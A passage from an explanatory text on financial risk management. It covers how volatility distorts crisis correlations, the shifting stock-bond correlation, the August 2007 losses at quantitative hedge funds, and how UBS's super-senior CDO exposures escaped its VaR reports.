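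The correction removes only part of the increase, since the corrected average still rose from 0.22 to 0.32. The test was also unlikely to detect a moderate change in a single month. Belgium's corrected correlation with Hong Kong was 0.37 during the turmoil and 0.18 over the full period, but the 0.37 had a standard error of 0.25. Forbes and Rigobon therefore counted Belgium as a case of no contagion, though "contagion not detected" would be fairer.

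Their correction also assumes that shocks run from Hong Kong to the other markets, with no feedback and no unobserved cause affecting both. Rigobon later wrote in *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, a review of the field, that feedback and omitted causes are two sources of bias whose size changes with volatility. In *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia allowed for the part of Hong Kong's volatility that was purely local. For plausible values of that part, they found contagion to 5 of 17 countries.

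### Falling markets and rising markets

Longin and Solnik (2000) avoided the bias that Forbes and Rigobon described. In *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, they measured correlation only in months when two markets both fell, or both rose, by more than a threshold. If returns are jointly normal, this correlation shrinks towards zero as the threshold becomes more extreme, so the bias cannot explain an increase.

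The study used 456 months of returns, from 1959 to 1996, and paired the US market with those of Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The table shows the estimates for the US and British markets, whose ordinary correlation was 0.52.

| Distance from the average month | Both markets below | Both markets above | Expected if normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 3 points | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
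| 5 points | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 8 points | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 points | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The correlation between large gains is roughly what the normal distribution predicts, but the correlation between large losses is higher. At the thresholds Longin and Solnik judged best for each country, the correlation averaged 0.51 for losses and 0.12 for gains across the four country pairs. The difference was statistically significant for every pair except the United States and Japan. They concluded that falling markets, rather than volatility alone, raise correlation.

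In the fitted model, a correlation of 0.68 between extreme losses corresponds to a tail dependence of about 0.5, about three times the 0.16 in the earlier Student t example. The estimate rests on very few months, but the October 1987 crash does not drive it, because the British market had 19 months with losses beyond 10%. The joint Student t model treats losses and gains alike, so it does not capture the difference between them.

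Diversifying within one country does not avoid the problem. Ang and Chen, in *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, compared groups of US stocks with the whole US market, using weekly returns from July 1963 to December 1998. When both were falling, the correlation averaged about 0.88, whereas a normal distribution would have implied 0.76. When both were rising, Ang and Chen could not distinguish the correlation from the value implied by a normal distribution. These correlations are higher than most, partly because each group is itself part of the market.

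The gap in correlation between falling and rising markets was larger for small companies and for shares that had recently done badly. It was also significant for oil companies and utilities, which investors often buy for protection in a downturn. Ang and Chen tried four models that allow falls and rises to differ. The best one let the market switch between separate regimes, but none reproduced the whole gap.

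Evidence from the 2008 crisis is less consistent. In *A Copula Approach on the Dynamics of Statistical Dependencies in the US*, Münnix and Schäfer (2011) estimated the average copula for pairs of 428 large US stocks, using returns over periods of half an hour to four hours from 2007 to 2010. Tail dependence was generally stronger from October 2008 to February 2010, but it fluctuated widely from one two-week period to the next. They write that using a normal copula would have been a dramatic mistake in the worst months.

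Between 15 October 2008 and 1 April 2009, the stocks' extreme gains coincided even more than their extreme losses did. Crises include sharp rallies, which cause losses for desks that have sold short. Over the full four years, extreme losses coincided more than extreme gains at the longer return intervals, where the normal copula also fit the data more closely. Those longer intervals are probably more relevant to a bank with a one-day VaR than the half-hourly results are.

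In *TailCoR*, Babić, Ley and colleagues (2020) introduced a measure of how strongly two markets move together in their extremes. They applied it to daily returns on 21 stock indices from January 2000 to July 2020, in three-year windows. The measure rose in 2007–2008 and again with COVID-19. They also tried to calculate Longin and Solnik's correlations in the same windows, but had too few extreme days.

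### What this means for the firm's VaR

Suppose the ten desks' results are jointly normal with constant volatility and a constant correlation of 0.2. The firm's VaR of 100 is then correct, even if someone later measures a much higher correlation on the most volatile days, because the VaR calculation already includes those days. If variance on the selected days were ten times its usual level, a true correlation of 0.2 would measure as 0.54. A risk manager who put 0.54 into the square-root formula and left the desks' VaRs unchanged would get an incorrect firm VaR of 145.

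That defence works for scattered days but not for a whole month of turmoil. If returns are normal with constant volatility, selecting only the days on which a market moves more than about 2.9 standard deviations gives a variance ten times the usual level. Such days occur about once a year. In Loretan and English's simulation, almost no quarter had a variance above 1.9 times the usual level. Forbes and Rigobon's corrections imply that Hong Kong's variance in the month after the crash was more than six times its level over the full period, so its volatility had almost certainly changed.

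The debate over contagion matters less to a bank than to economic theory, because if volatility has changed, the firm's VaR is wrong even when there is no contagion in Forbes and Rigobon's sense. In the earlier model, each desk's result is a market movement plus a part of its own with four times the variance. If the variance of the market part rises to 6.5 times its old level and nothing else changes, each desk still responds to the market as before. But the correlation between desks rises from 0.2 to 0.62, each desk's VaR rises from 18.9 to 27.4, and the firm's VaR rises from 100 to 222, more than twice what its board approved.

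The data can usually show whether volatility has changed, because turbulent days come in clusters, but they are much worse at showing whether the links between markets have also changed. Longin and Solnik's results rule out a normal distribution with constant parameters but are consistent with two explanations. The links may tighten when markets fall, or the same lopsided distribution may have applied throughout, with its worst part visible only in bad months. Boyer and colleagues add that correlations change over time, but not in step with stressful conditions. Under either explanation of Longin and Solnik's results, a correlation estimated from ordinary days is a poor guide to the days that threaten the firm.

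Loretan and English conclude that banks should include volatile periods in the data they use to estimate correlations, and that anyone who tests a portfolio against high volatility should raise the correlations too. They also describe a case from 1994, when interest rates moved together across countries to an unusual degree. Bankers Trust reported that this had reduced the benefits of diversification, and it responded by withdrawing from substantial positions.

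### Government bonds as a counterweight

Among the major assets, US government bonds are the clearest exception to the traders' saying, though not in every period. Econbrowser's *Understanding Bond-Stock Price Comovements* (2026) reports regressions of ten-year Treasury returns on US stock returns, using daily data in 90-day windows from 1981 to 2025. Bonds and shares mostly moved in the same direction in the 1980s and 1990s, then began to move in opposite directions around 2000. Pflueger (2026) finds a similar pattern in the United States, Britain and the euro area. Bonds moved strongly against shares from 2000 to 2022 and have since shifted back towards moving with them, though she marks this latest change as uncertain.

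In *Financial Markets, Oil Prices, and Supply-Side Risks*, Mertens and Wasserburger (2026) explain the reversals by the kind of shock that investors fear most. When demand collapses, as it did in 2008, profits and inflation both fall, so shares lose value while yields drop and bond prices rise. In a supply shock, such as an oil shortage, profits fall but inflation rises, so shares and bonds lose value together.

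The correlation between share prices and bond yields, measured over five years of monthly data, was about −0.5 in the 1990s, turned positive in the early 2000s and has been negative again since the early 2020s. Bond prices fall when yields rise, so a negative correlation means that bonds and shares tend to fall together. Üstün (2026) discusses a chart of this correlation in *ABD’de Hisse-Tahvil Korelasyonunda Yön Değişimi* and puts the peak above 0.6, around 2015.

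These swings are large enough to matter for limits. If one desk holds shares and another holds Treasuries, each with a VaR of 18.9, their combined VaR would be about 17 at the 2015 correlation, less than either desk's VaR alone, and about 33 at the 1990s correlation. This calculation assumes that the correlation between share and Treasury prices is equal and opposite to the correlation between share prices and Treasury yields.

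### From August 2024 to 2026

At the start of August 2024, investors unwound yen carry trades, in which they had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy higher-yielding assets elsewhere. On 5 August, Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4% and the US S&P 500 fell 3%. Treasury prices rose over the first days of the month, which cushioned the losses of a bank that relied on bonds to offset shares. The Nikkei gained about 10% on 6 August, and an episode that short barely affects a correlation estimated from 500 days of data.

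In April 2025 Treasuries at first cushioned losses on shares, then failed to. The S&P 500 fell by more than 10% in the two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs on 2 April, and Treasury prices rose. The following week the ten-year yield climbed from about 4% to about 4.5%, and on some days shares and Treasuries fell together. The reasons are still disputed. Neuberger Berman's *Confusing Correlations* argues that the data do not support one popular explanation, that China, Japan and other governments sold American assets in retaliation.

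By September 2026 investors were asking whether high yields would make such joint losses normal. Scotiabank analysts, quoted in Axios' *Why the relationship between stocks and bonds broke down* (2026), note that higher yields have tended to go with lower share prices when the ten-year yield is above 5%. Advisor Perspectives' *Treasury Yields Above 5.25% Change Everything* (2026) puts the threshold slightly higher and warns that yields were approaching it. The evidence for an exact threshold looks thin, because Scotiabank's pattern comes mainly from one period, the late 1960s to the late 1990s, and inflation may have caused both the high yields and the joint losses.

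The volatilities of US shares and Treasuries have also become more closely linked. Steil (2026), in *Rising Stock-Bond Volatility Correlation Is Undermining Global Risk Models*, compares the VIX and the MOVE, which measure the volatility investors expect in each market. The correlation between the two indices reached about 0.4 in the 2008 crisis and then fell back. In June 2026 it was above 0.5 with no acute crisis under way. This suggests that the VaRs of share desks and bond desks will rise at the same time. It does not show that shares and bonds lose money on the same days, because both markets can become volatile while their prices move in opposite directions.

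Steil wants regulators to make banks recheck their models against the correlations seen since the pandemic. That would be better than assuming that bonds will always rise when shares fall. But a bank would still rely on one estimated correlation, and in April 2025 the relation between shares and Treasuries changed direction within about a week.

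## The August 2007 losses of quantitative funds

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares with computer models, had record losses. Traders called it the "quant quake". The S&P 500 rose by about 1.5% that week, despite falling 3% on the Thursday. The funds lost together mainly because they held similar positions. A bank cannot estimate this kind of correlation from the price history of markets.

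### Market-neutral investing

Most of the funds with the largest losses were market-neutral. A market-neutral fund buys shares it expects to do well and sells short an equal value of shares it expects to do badly. If it holds $100 million on each side and all shares fall by 5%, it loses $5 million on the shares it bought and gains $5 million on the shares it shorted. It makes money when the shares it bought do better than the shares it shorted, whatever the market does. Managers usually also balance the two sides' sensitivity to the market, because some shares fall further than others in a general decline.

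These funds spread their money over hundreds of shares, so news about one company hardly affects them. Their returns are usually steady but small, which tempts managers to borrow. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, give the example of a fund with $25 million of capital that buys $100 million of shares and shorts another $100 million. Its positions total $200 million, so its leverage is 8:1. If the shares it bought do 1% worse than those it shorted, it loses $1 million, or 4% of its capital.

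Managers also expected little exposure to one another. *The Liquidity Crunch in Quant Equities* (Daniel, 2007) explains why Goldman Sachs's asset management arm expected this. The firm defined and weighted its stock-picking signals in its own way, and past correlations suggested that other managers had little exposure to them. Each holding was also small and easy to sell. The firm had seen quantitative funds grow, but not how far other hedge funds and trading desks had moved into the same strategies.

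Khandani and Lo give reasons to expect much more overlap. Managers test their models on the same historical data, so they tend to find the same patterns and make the same bets. Many also use the same commercial software to control risk. By the start of 2007, the long/short equity funds in one large database managed more than $160 billion.

### A simulated fund

Hedge funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy and looked for signs of other people's selling in its returns. Each day the strategy buys the previous day's losers and shorts the previous day's winners:

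wᵢ = −(1/N) × (Rᵢ − Rₘ)

Here wᵢ is the position in share i, Rᵢ is that share's return on the previous day, and Rₘ is the average of that day's returns across all N shares. If shares rose by 1% on average, a share that rose by 3% gets a short position and a share that fell by 1% gets a long position of the same size. The positions always sum to zero.

The strategy normally profits because prices that have moved sharply tend to move part of the way back. It loses when they keep moving in the same direction, as they might if a large fund needs several days to sell. A sudden run of losses is therefore a clue that someone is unwinding a big portfolio.

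Khandani and Lo applied the strategy to about 3,700 US stocks. Before trading costs, its average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006 as competition grew. To earn as much in 2006 as in 1998, a fund would have needed leverage of nearly 8:1, so they used 8:1 for the realistic version. They call 2:1 unleveraged, meaning $100 million of capital for $100 million of long positions and $100 million of short positions.

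| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Strategy, unleveraged | Strategy, 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The unleveraged strategy lost 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday, which is 7.6 standard deviations at the previous year's volatility. After Friday's rebound it was down only 0.43% for the week.

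A leveraged fund's loss for the week depended on how it reacted. It lost 1.7% if it kept its positions the same size, and 5.5% if it reset its leverage to 8:1 every evening. If it sold everything on Thursday evening, it lost 24%.

Khandani and Lo concluded that someone had probably sold one or more large market-neutral portfolios quickly. The quick rebound suggests that a shortage of buyers had moved prices, since bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect. Large sales of ordinary share portfolios are an unlikely cause, because the market as a whole rose on Tuesday and Wednesday. The strategy also lost most on companies of intermediate size, where large quantitative funds would be most active because the biggest companies offered them little profit and shares in the smallest were too hard to trade.

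Press reports about actual funds fit these dates. One Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and a major Renaissance fund was down 8.7% by about the 9th. The following week, newspapers reported losses for the month of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently profitable funds.

The episode is barely visible in monthly data. An index of equity market-neutral funds lost only 0.39% in August, partly because the rebound came in the same month. Khandani and Lo also warn that funds choose whether to report to hedge fund databases, and that many of the funds in the news did not report to theirs.

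They found stronger evidence of links between types of fund. Multi-strategy funds, which trade in several markets, could spread trouble from credit markets to shares. The absolute correlation between the multi-strategy fund index and long/short equity funds rose by 69 percentage points from 1994–2000 to 2001–2007. The index's absolute correlation with equity market-neutral funds, the group closest to the losses, rose by only 16 points.

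The simulated strategy may have shown some stress in August 1998, when Russia's default led to the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. In Khandani and Lo's figures, the strategy lost 1.62% on 31 August and gained 6.59% the next day, which looks like a milder version of the August 2007 pattern. Khandani and Lo thought it showed no stress at all in August 1998.

### Timing the sales

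In a second paper with the main title *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) tried to establish what the sellers had held and when they sold. They built five portfolios from the S&P 1500, a broad index of US stocks. Each portfolio held the top tenth of stocks on one measure and shorted the bottom tenth. Three of the measures were how cheap a share was relative to the company's book value, earnings or cash flow. The other two were recent returns and earnings growth.

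If funds were unwinding portfolios like these, trading should have been unusually heavy in stocks at both ends of the rankings. The rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading activity between stocks in early August, up from no more than 5% at any time before July.

Khandani and Lo also used records of about 805 million trades to simulate a market maker, a trader who earns small profits by buying when others are in a hurry to sell and selling when they are in a hurry to buy. Every five minutes, their simulated trader bought the stocks that had just fallen most and shorted those that had just risen most. Together with the five portfolios, this gave them a timetable:

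- **Wednesday 1 August.** A first wave of selling began at about 10:45 in the morning and ended by 11:30. Portfolios that favoured shares with low prices relative to book value or earnings fell, while the other three gained a little.
- **Monday 6 August.** A larger wave began when the market opened and lasted until about 1 p.m., with financial shares among the worst affected. The simulated market maker lost money across all stocks for the first time since the data began in July. The daily strategy still gained 0.50%, which is why the earlier study missed this wave.
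- **Tuesday 7 August.** The selling continued, mainly in shares chosen for strong recent returns or high cash flow.
- **Wednesday 8 and Thursday 9 August.** The market maker lost money in almost every group of stocks. With 8:1 leverage, the portfolio of shares with strong recent returns would have lost about 31% over the two days.
- **Friday 10 August.** All five portfolios rebounded sharply. By Monday's close each was within 2% of its value on the morning of the 8th.

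Khandani and Lo suspect that losses became much worse on Wednesday because some market makers stopped trading that day. Selling alone does not explain the change, since it had been heavy all week. By 2007 many market makers were hedge funds, which have no duty to keep buying in a falling market, and they had lost money on Monday and Tuesday. Those who stayed could do very well, as positions that the daily strategy opened on 8 August and held for five days earned 8.20% without leverage.

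The evidence for this withdrawal is weaker than the evidence for the sales. Khandani and Lo cite a jump in price impact, the amount by which a trade of a given size moves the price. The jump came on Friday 10 August, two days after the market makers supposedly left, and price impact had already been rising since July. They estimate that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved prices as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July, though the size of that gap depends heavily on their choice of a logarithmic formula.

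Khandani and Lo describe their hypotheses as "speculative, tentative, and based solely on indirect evidence". They had no access to the trading records of the funds or the banks that lent to them, and could not tell whether the first seller had to sell or chose to reduce risk. Market participants support their main point. In a statement on 13 August, Goldman Sachs (2007) blamed overlapping trades, higher volatility and higher correlations. Fund managers had some incentive to favour this explanation, because it implied that their models would work again once the selling stopped, but the rebound is also consistent with it.

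### From credit losses to share sales

The accounts of Daniel and of Khandani and Lo can be put together as a sequence:

1. Some hedge funds and bank trading desks lost money on mortgages and other credit in June and July. Funds take several business days to value their holdings after the end of a month, so many managers probably learned the full extent of July's losses in early August.
2. These managers needed cash but could not easily sell their credit positions. They sold shares from their quantitative portfolios, which were easy to trade, tied up a lot of collateral and had been doing badly.
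3. To close a market-neutral portfolio, a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back those it has shorted. This pushed prices against every other fund with similar positions.
4. The other funds now had losses too. Some reached their own risk limits or stop-losses, which are rules for selling after a loss of a given size. Others reached limits set by their lenders. They sold as well.
5. Market makers bought less, so each new sale moved prices further.

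Crowding is enough to cause such losses, even if the shares have nothing else in common. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and shorts those with even ones. If one large fund closes its positions quickly, every other fund that follows the strategy loses money, even if its positions would normally be well diversified.

### How limits spread the losses

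A fund at its lender's leverage limit of 8:1 has to reduce its positions by about 1% whenever it loses 1% of its capital, so it trades about $8 of shares for every $1 it loses. The limit protects the lender, and it also protects the fund if no other funds are selling at the same time.

Now suppose that many such funds hold the same portfolio, and that selling 10% of their combined holdings moves prices against them by 1%. An outsider who holds the same shares sells an amount equal to 10% of the funds' holdings. The funds lose 8% of their capital, so they sell 8% of their positions. That moves prices another 0.8%, which causes another loss and another sale. By the time the selling stops, the funds have lost about 25% of their capital, about three times what they lost from the outsider's sale alone.

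With a limit of 4:1, the first loss would be 4% and the final loss about 6.5%. Halving the leverage cuts the final loss by almost three-quarters because it reduces each round of selling as well as the first loss. If the funds had no limit and could wait, they would lose only the initial 8% or 4%. The example shows how limits can turn a modest loss into a severe one, although it leaves out new buyers, who ended the selling in August 2007.

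Lenders can make the spiral worse by tightening their terms. Markus Brunnermeier, whose work Khandani and Lo summarise, estimated that total expected losses on mortgages were about as large as a fairly common 2% to 3% fall in the US stock market. He argued that the crisis grew because lower prices and higher volatility led lenders to demand more collateral. If a lender cuts a fund's maximum leverage from 8:1 to 6:1, the fund must sell a quarter of its positions even if it has lost nothing.

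A fund at its VaR limit must halve its positions if volatility doubles. When volatility is low, the same limit allows larger positions. Khandani and Lo note that market-neutral strategies themselves help to dampen price movements, so their success in quiet years made their risks look smaller and justified more borrowing.

Economists call this kind of risk endogenous, meaning that it depends on how traders respond to it. A VaR calculation based on past prices largely treats losses as independent of what the fund does. The quantitative funds' historical data included no week in which most of them tried to sell the same shares, so the funds got no warning of one from their models.

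Each manager still had good reason to sell. Daniel describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by selling slowly but each manager wants to get out before the others. Nobody could be sure on Wednesday evening that prices would recover on Friday, and a fund with 8:1 leverage could not survive many more days like that Wednesday. Removing the limits would have protected the group from this spiral but exposed each fund to ruin if prices had kept falling. Lower leverage beforehand would have been safer, but Khandani and Lo point out that competition discourages it, because a fund that borrows more can report better returns than rivals that borrow less.

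### One manager's correlations

Kane and Enos (2008) published the returns of their own market-neutral portfolio in *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity*. The standard deviation of its daily returns was 0.228% from January 2005 to 7 August 2007. The portfolio then lost about 4% on 8 August and another 4% on 9 August, each more than six times its largest daily loss in the previous two and a half years.

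They also compared their portfolio with a simulated strategy that bets on share prices reversing after three days. The two approaches trade at different speeds, and for at least a decade managers had relied on such strategies being nearly uncorrelated. The correlation was 18% from January to July 2007 but 84% from 1 to 15 August, because both lost money and then recovered on the same days.

The 84% correlation comes from only 11 trading days and depends mostly on four of them. Higher volatility is also a simpler explanation for it than a change in how the strategies were related. Kane and Enos's figures imply that their portfolio's variance in those 11 days was roughly 75 times its usual level. Under Boyer and colleagues' formula for how volatility inflates measured correlation, that increase alone would turn a correlation of 0.18 into about 0.85.

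Both strategies lost money when a risk manager would have expected one to offset the other. But, as with the ten desks, volatility did more damage than correlation. If each strategy were run by a desk with a VaR of 18.9, the two desks' combined VaR would be about 29 at a correlation of 0.18 and 36 at 0.84. That is an increase of about 25%, while one portfolio had two losses that week of more than 17 times its usual standard deviation.

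### Twenty-five standard deviations

David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns are normally distributed, the chance of a loss that large on any one day is about 3 in 10¹³⁸. Salmon (2007) replied in *One Question for David Viniar* that such moves do not happen, and quoted the economist Brad DeLong's remark that the universe is too young to have produced even one 16-standard-deviation event.

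The remark is best read as evidence that the model was wrong. Suppose someone had thought the chance of a serious error in the model was one in a million, and that even with such an error a loss this large would occur on only one day in 10,000. After one such day, a serious error would still be more than 10¹²⁰ times as likely as a correct model.

Assuming fatter tails would fix only part of the problem. Under a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a loss of 25 standard deviations happens about once in 2,000 years of trading. One such loss is conceivable, but several in one week are not if the days are independent. The more plausible error is in the standard deviation, which was estimated in calmer times, before volatility rose several-fold.

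Figures for Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund suggest where such numbers came from. According to Daniel, the fund held enough cash to survive a 30% loss, which it regarded as a 10-standard-deviation month. That implies a standard deviation of 3% a month, or about 1.4% a week. MarketWatch's *Goldman's GEO fund gets $3 billion injection* (2007) reported that the fund lost about a third of its value in one week, which is roughly 23 standard deviations by that estimate. The same estimate must have made the 30% reserve seem extremely cautious.

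Salmon also objected that markets had not been especially volatile. That was true of the share indices but irrelevant to a market-neutral fund, whose risk lies in the difference between the returns on the shares it owns and the shares it has shorted. Daniel remarks that someone who did not follow the quantitative signals might have missed the event.

### Losses at banks

Most of the documented losses were in hedge funds, but Morgan Stanley also lost about $480 million on quantitative strategies in its own trading during the quarter that ended on 31 August 2007. On its earnings call, the bank described these strategies as market-neutral, with little or no exposure to any index. The losses peaked during the selling in early August, and the bank then made back some of the money on much smaller positions. The losses were spread across several groups within the firm, according to Euromoney's *Morgan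 Stanley takes hedge fund hit*.

Morgan Stanley (2007) reported in its quarterly filing that its largest single-day loss was $390 million. Its average one-day VaR that quarter was $87 million at the 95% level and $128 million at the 99% level. Trading losses exceeded the 95% VaR on six days, compared with the three the bank expects in a quarter. Losses had not exceeded it on any day in the previous six months.

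Higher correlation between types of risk cannot explain a loss of that size. Even if all four types had become perfectly correlated, the total VaR would have risen only from $87 million to about $150 million, the sum of the bank's average VaRs for interest rates and credit, equities, currencies and commodities. The average VaR for equities was just $43 million, so most of the error was probably in that figure, where the model had allowed for diversification among thousands of shares and between long and short positions.

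Using only more recent data would not have helped much. Morgan Stanley calculated VaR from four years of market history, but one year would have given the same average of $87 million. Neither period included a mass sale of quantitative portfolios.

These figures show that losses on similar strategies can hit several parts of a bank at once, and that the bank's VaR can badly understate those losses. They don't show whether each group stayed within its limit. The losses did not threaten Morgan Stanley's survival, since its revenue from selling and trading equities still rose 16% to $1.8 billion that quarter.

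Goldman Sachs was exposed through its Global Equity Opportunities fund, which held clients' money. It put $2 billion of its own into the fund, alongside $1 billion from outside investors, and said that it saw an attractive opportunity. Daniel gives another reason, which is that the fund had to reduce its leverage and would otherwise have had to sell into a market with few buyers. A limit on trading desks would not normally cover such an investment, because a fund's losses fall on its investors until the bank chooses to step in.

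Banks may also have started the selling. Khandani and Lo suspect, among others, multi-strategy hedge funds and bank desks that traded with the firm's own money. If a bank did start it, its attempt to reduce risk after losing money on mortgages could have caused losses on shares at another bank that held no mortgages. A bank's limit hierarchy can add up the positions of its own desks, but not similar positions at other firms.

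Quantitative equity funds lost money together again in June and July 2025, this time gradually over several weeks. Daily VaR limits are poorly suited to such losses. A desk with a daily VaR of 0.7% could lose 0.1% a day for 40 days and be down 4% without exceeding its VaR once. A stop-loss on the running total would eventually be triggered, but desks with similar positions would reach theirs at about the same time.

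## The 2008 crisis at UBS and in supervisors' reviews

In early August 2007, around the time quantitative funds began selling, UBS, the largest Swiss bank, learned how heavily it depended on US mortgages. By mid-2008 it had written down its assets by about $42.8 billion, far more than most of its competitors. The losses came from separate businesses with different purposes, all of which depended on American borrowers continuing to pay their debts.

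The main public account of the crisis at UBS is *Subprime Crisis* (2008), in which the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the bank's supervisor, summarized its investigation. The commission relied partly on UBS's inquiry into itself and kept its detailed findings confidential, so outsiders cannot check how it weighed the evidence. It conceded that supervisors had missed the danger. But it also concluded that UBS had violated the legal requirement of proper business conduct, so it was not simply defending the bank.

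### Three businesses

The largest losses arose on the desk that created collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO holds many asset-backed securities, each of which pays investors from a pool of loans, such as mortgages, car loans or credit card debts. The CDO divides the income from these securities among several classes of investors, or tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. The super-senior tranche loses money only after losses have used up all the others.

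Super-senior tranches were rated AAA, the top credit rating, and paid so little interest that outside investors were hard to find. The CDO desk therefore kept them. UBS also bought $20.8 billion of super-senior tranches from third parties, according to its report to shareholders, which Salmon quotes in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. The bank held about $50 billion of super-senior tranches before the crisis and later wrote them down by about $21.7 billion.

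UBS also kept a group liquidity portfolio, a reserve of assets it expected to be able to sell or borrow against if it suddenly needed cash. The reserve had once included many Japanese government bonds. But the bank's credit controllers downgraded Japan, and from late 2002 the unit that ran the reserve replaced many of these bonds with US asset-backed securities, according to a passage quoted in *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds* (Varma, 2008). The new securities had high ratings and paid more.

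By June 2007 the unit held $30 billion of them. About 95% depended on US assets, according to FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes*. The traders had assumed they could sell everything within a month at an acceptable price, but they could not, and UBS wrote down its liquidity reserves by $1.99 billion.

Dillon Read Capital Management was an in-house investment business that let wealthy clients put money into riskier strategies. It held few super-senior tranches but did buy net interest margin securities, which pay investors from the interest left after a mortgage pool has paid its other investors. UBS closed the business in May 2007, less than a year after its launch. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission attributes about 22% of the write-downs, roughly $9.4 billion, to it.

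These figures leave almost $10 billion that the public report does not break down by business. Part of it probably came from the "warehouse", where UBS held unhedged securities until it had enough to build a CDO.

The three businesses held these positions for different reasons. The CDO desk kept what it could not easily sell, the liquidity managers wanted a better yield than government bonds offered, and Dillon Read wanted high returns. Someone who classified the positions by purpose or credit rating could have taken them for three different risks. In August 2007, UBS had CHF 173.8 billion of positions that would lose value if the US mortgage market fell and CHF 66.1 billion that would gain. The difference of CHF 107.7 billion was almost nine times the bank's net profit for 2006.

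UBS reported a net loss of CHF 4.4 billion for 2007, almost all of it from US housing. The rest of the bank did well, and wealth management had record profits. Diversification across businesses was therefore still working, but the mortgage losses were too large for the other profits to cover.

Other large banks shared UBS's problems. In *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), a review of eleven large firms, the Senior Supervisors Group identified concentrated exposure to securities built from subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) as the main source of losses up to the end of 2007. The FCIC, the official US inquiry into the crisis, found that senior executives at UBS, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch apparently did not accept or perhaps even understand the risks of the CDOs their firms were creating.

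### The diversification inside a CDO

Suppose a CDO holds 100 mortgage securities of $10 million each, and each has a 10% chance of becoming worthless. The junior tranches absorb the first $400 million of losses, so the super-senior tranche loses money only if more than 40 securities fail. If the securities fail independently, the chance of that is less than one in a quadrillion. If they fail only all together, when house prices fall across the country, the super-senior tranche has a 10% chance of losing everything.

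The top tranche is safe only if house prices in California and Florida do not fall together, although each mortgage security is equally risky whether they do or not. A bank makes the same assumption about its desks, that they will not all lose money together, when it lets their limits add up to more than the firm's. At UBS, part of the error about correlation was therefore inside the instrument, and a risk manager who looked only at correlations between desks would have missed it.

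Some firms told the Senior Supervisors Group that investors had relied too heavily on assumptions about diversification benefits that turned out to be inaccurate. The group also explains why AAA ratings on CDOs misled people. A highly rated company's bonds are exposed mainly to trouble at that company, whereas a CDO tends to be more sensitive to shocks that hit the whole economy. A super-senior tranche also becomes more sensitive as losses erode the tranches below it, so its price may hardly change for years and then fall at an increasing rate.

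Super-senior tranches were too new to have much price history, so several firms instead used the history of AAA corporate bonds, whose prices had been very stable.

### How the positions dropped out of the risk reports

UBS treated its super-senior tranches as "VaR neutral", meaning they added almost nothing to measured risk, so they did not appear in important internal risk reports. Most business lines also had no limit on the nominal size of such positions. A limit of this kind might have caught risks that VaR missed.

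Netting hid more of the exposure from senior managers, who saw mortgage positions only after the bank had subtracted its hedges. A position the bank considered fully hedged did not show up at all. For many super-senior tranches, UBS had bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses. Its analysis of past prices suggested that losses would never exceed that amount, so the desk counted these positions as fully hedged.

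If UBS held a $1 billion tranche with protection against the first $40 million of losses, the net report would show zero, although UBS would bear any loss beyond $40 million. In the passages Salmon quotes, positions with this kind of protection account for about 63% of the bank's super-senior losses up to the end of 2007.

Stress tests, the main risk management tool of the bank's executive board, should have revealed this, but the scenarios were too mild, and UBS had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a news article about the shareholder report, adds that the bank based its VaR and stress tests on five good years and did not analyse the risks specific to housing.

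UBS would have needed more than a severe scenario to foresee its losses. The journalist Haessig describes an early UBS test that assumed a 20% to 30% fall in US property prices, roughly matching the later fall in house prices. The test predicted a loss of only $500 million on $25 billion of mortgage investments, or 2%, whereas UBS wrote off about 43% of its super-senior tranches. The holdings differed, but the gap suggests that the test went wrong in converting lower property prices into losses on securities.

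The limits may have encouraged the build-up. UBS's board was cautious about risk, and the bank repeatedly refused requests to take more of it in lending to heavily indebted companies. But super-senior tranches used up little of the VaR limit, and until mid-2007 UBS had no hard limit on the size of its balance sheet. The investment bank could also borrow through the parent company at favourable rates. If tranches earned 0.2% a year more than they cost to finance, a desk would need $50 billion of them to make $100 million a year, and the VaR limit would do little to prevent a position that large.

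The Swiss Federal Banking Commission does not go quite that far, and VaR limits did constrain some of the business. In May 2007 managers in the fixed-income division wrote that further growth in securitisation would require substantially higher VaR limits. The commission found no evidence that anyone had knowingly taken reckless risks to earn a bonus. The desk kept adding super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests that its managers thought the tranches were safe.

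### Wrong-way risk

UBS also insured some of its CDO tranches with monoline insurers, companies that sell only insurance against losses on debt. The bank kept the difference between the interest on the tranches and the price of the insurance, which looked like a small, nearly riskless profit.

But the monolines had insured many similar securities for other banks. If mortgages did badly enough for UBS to need its insurance, those banks would be making claims at the same time. This is an example of wrong-way risk, the risk that the company on the other side of a contract becomes less able to pay just as it comes to owe more.

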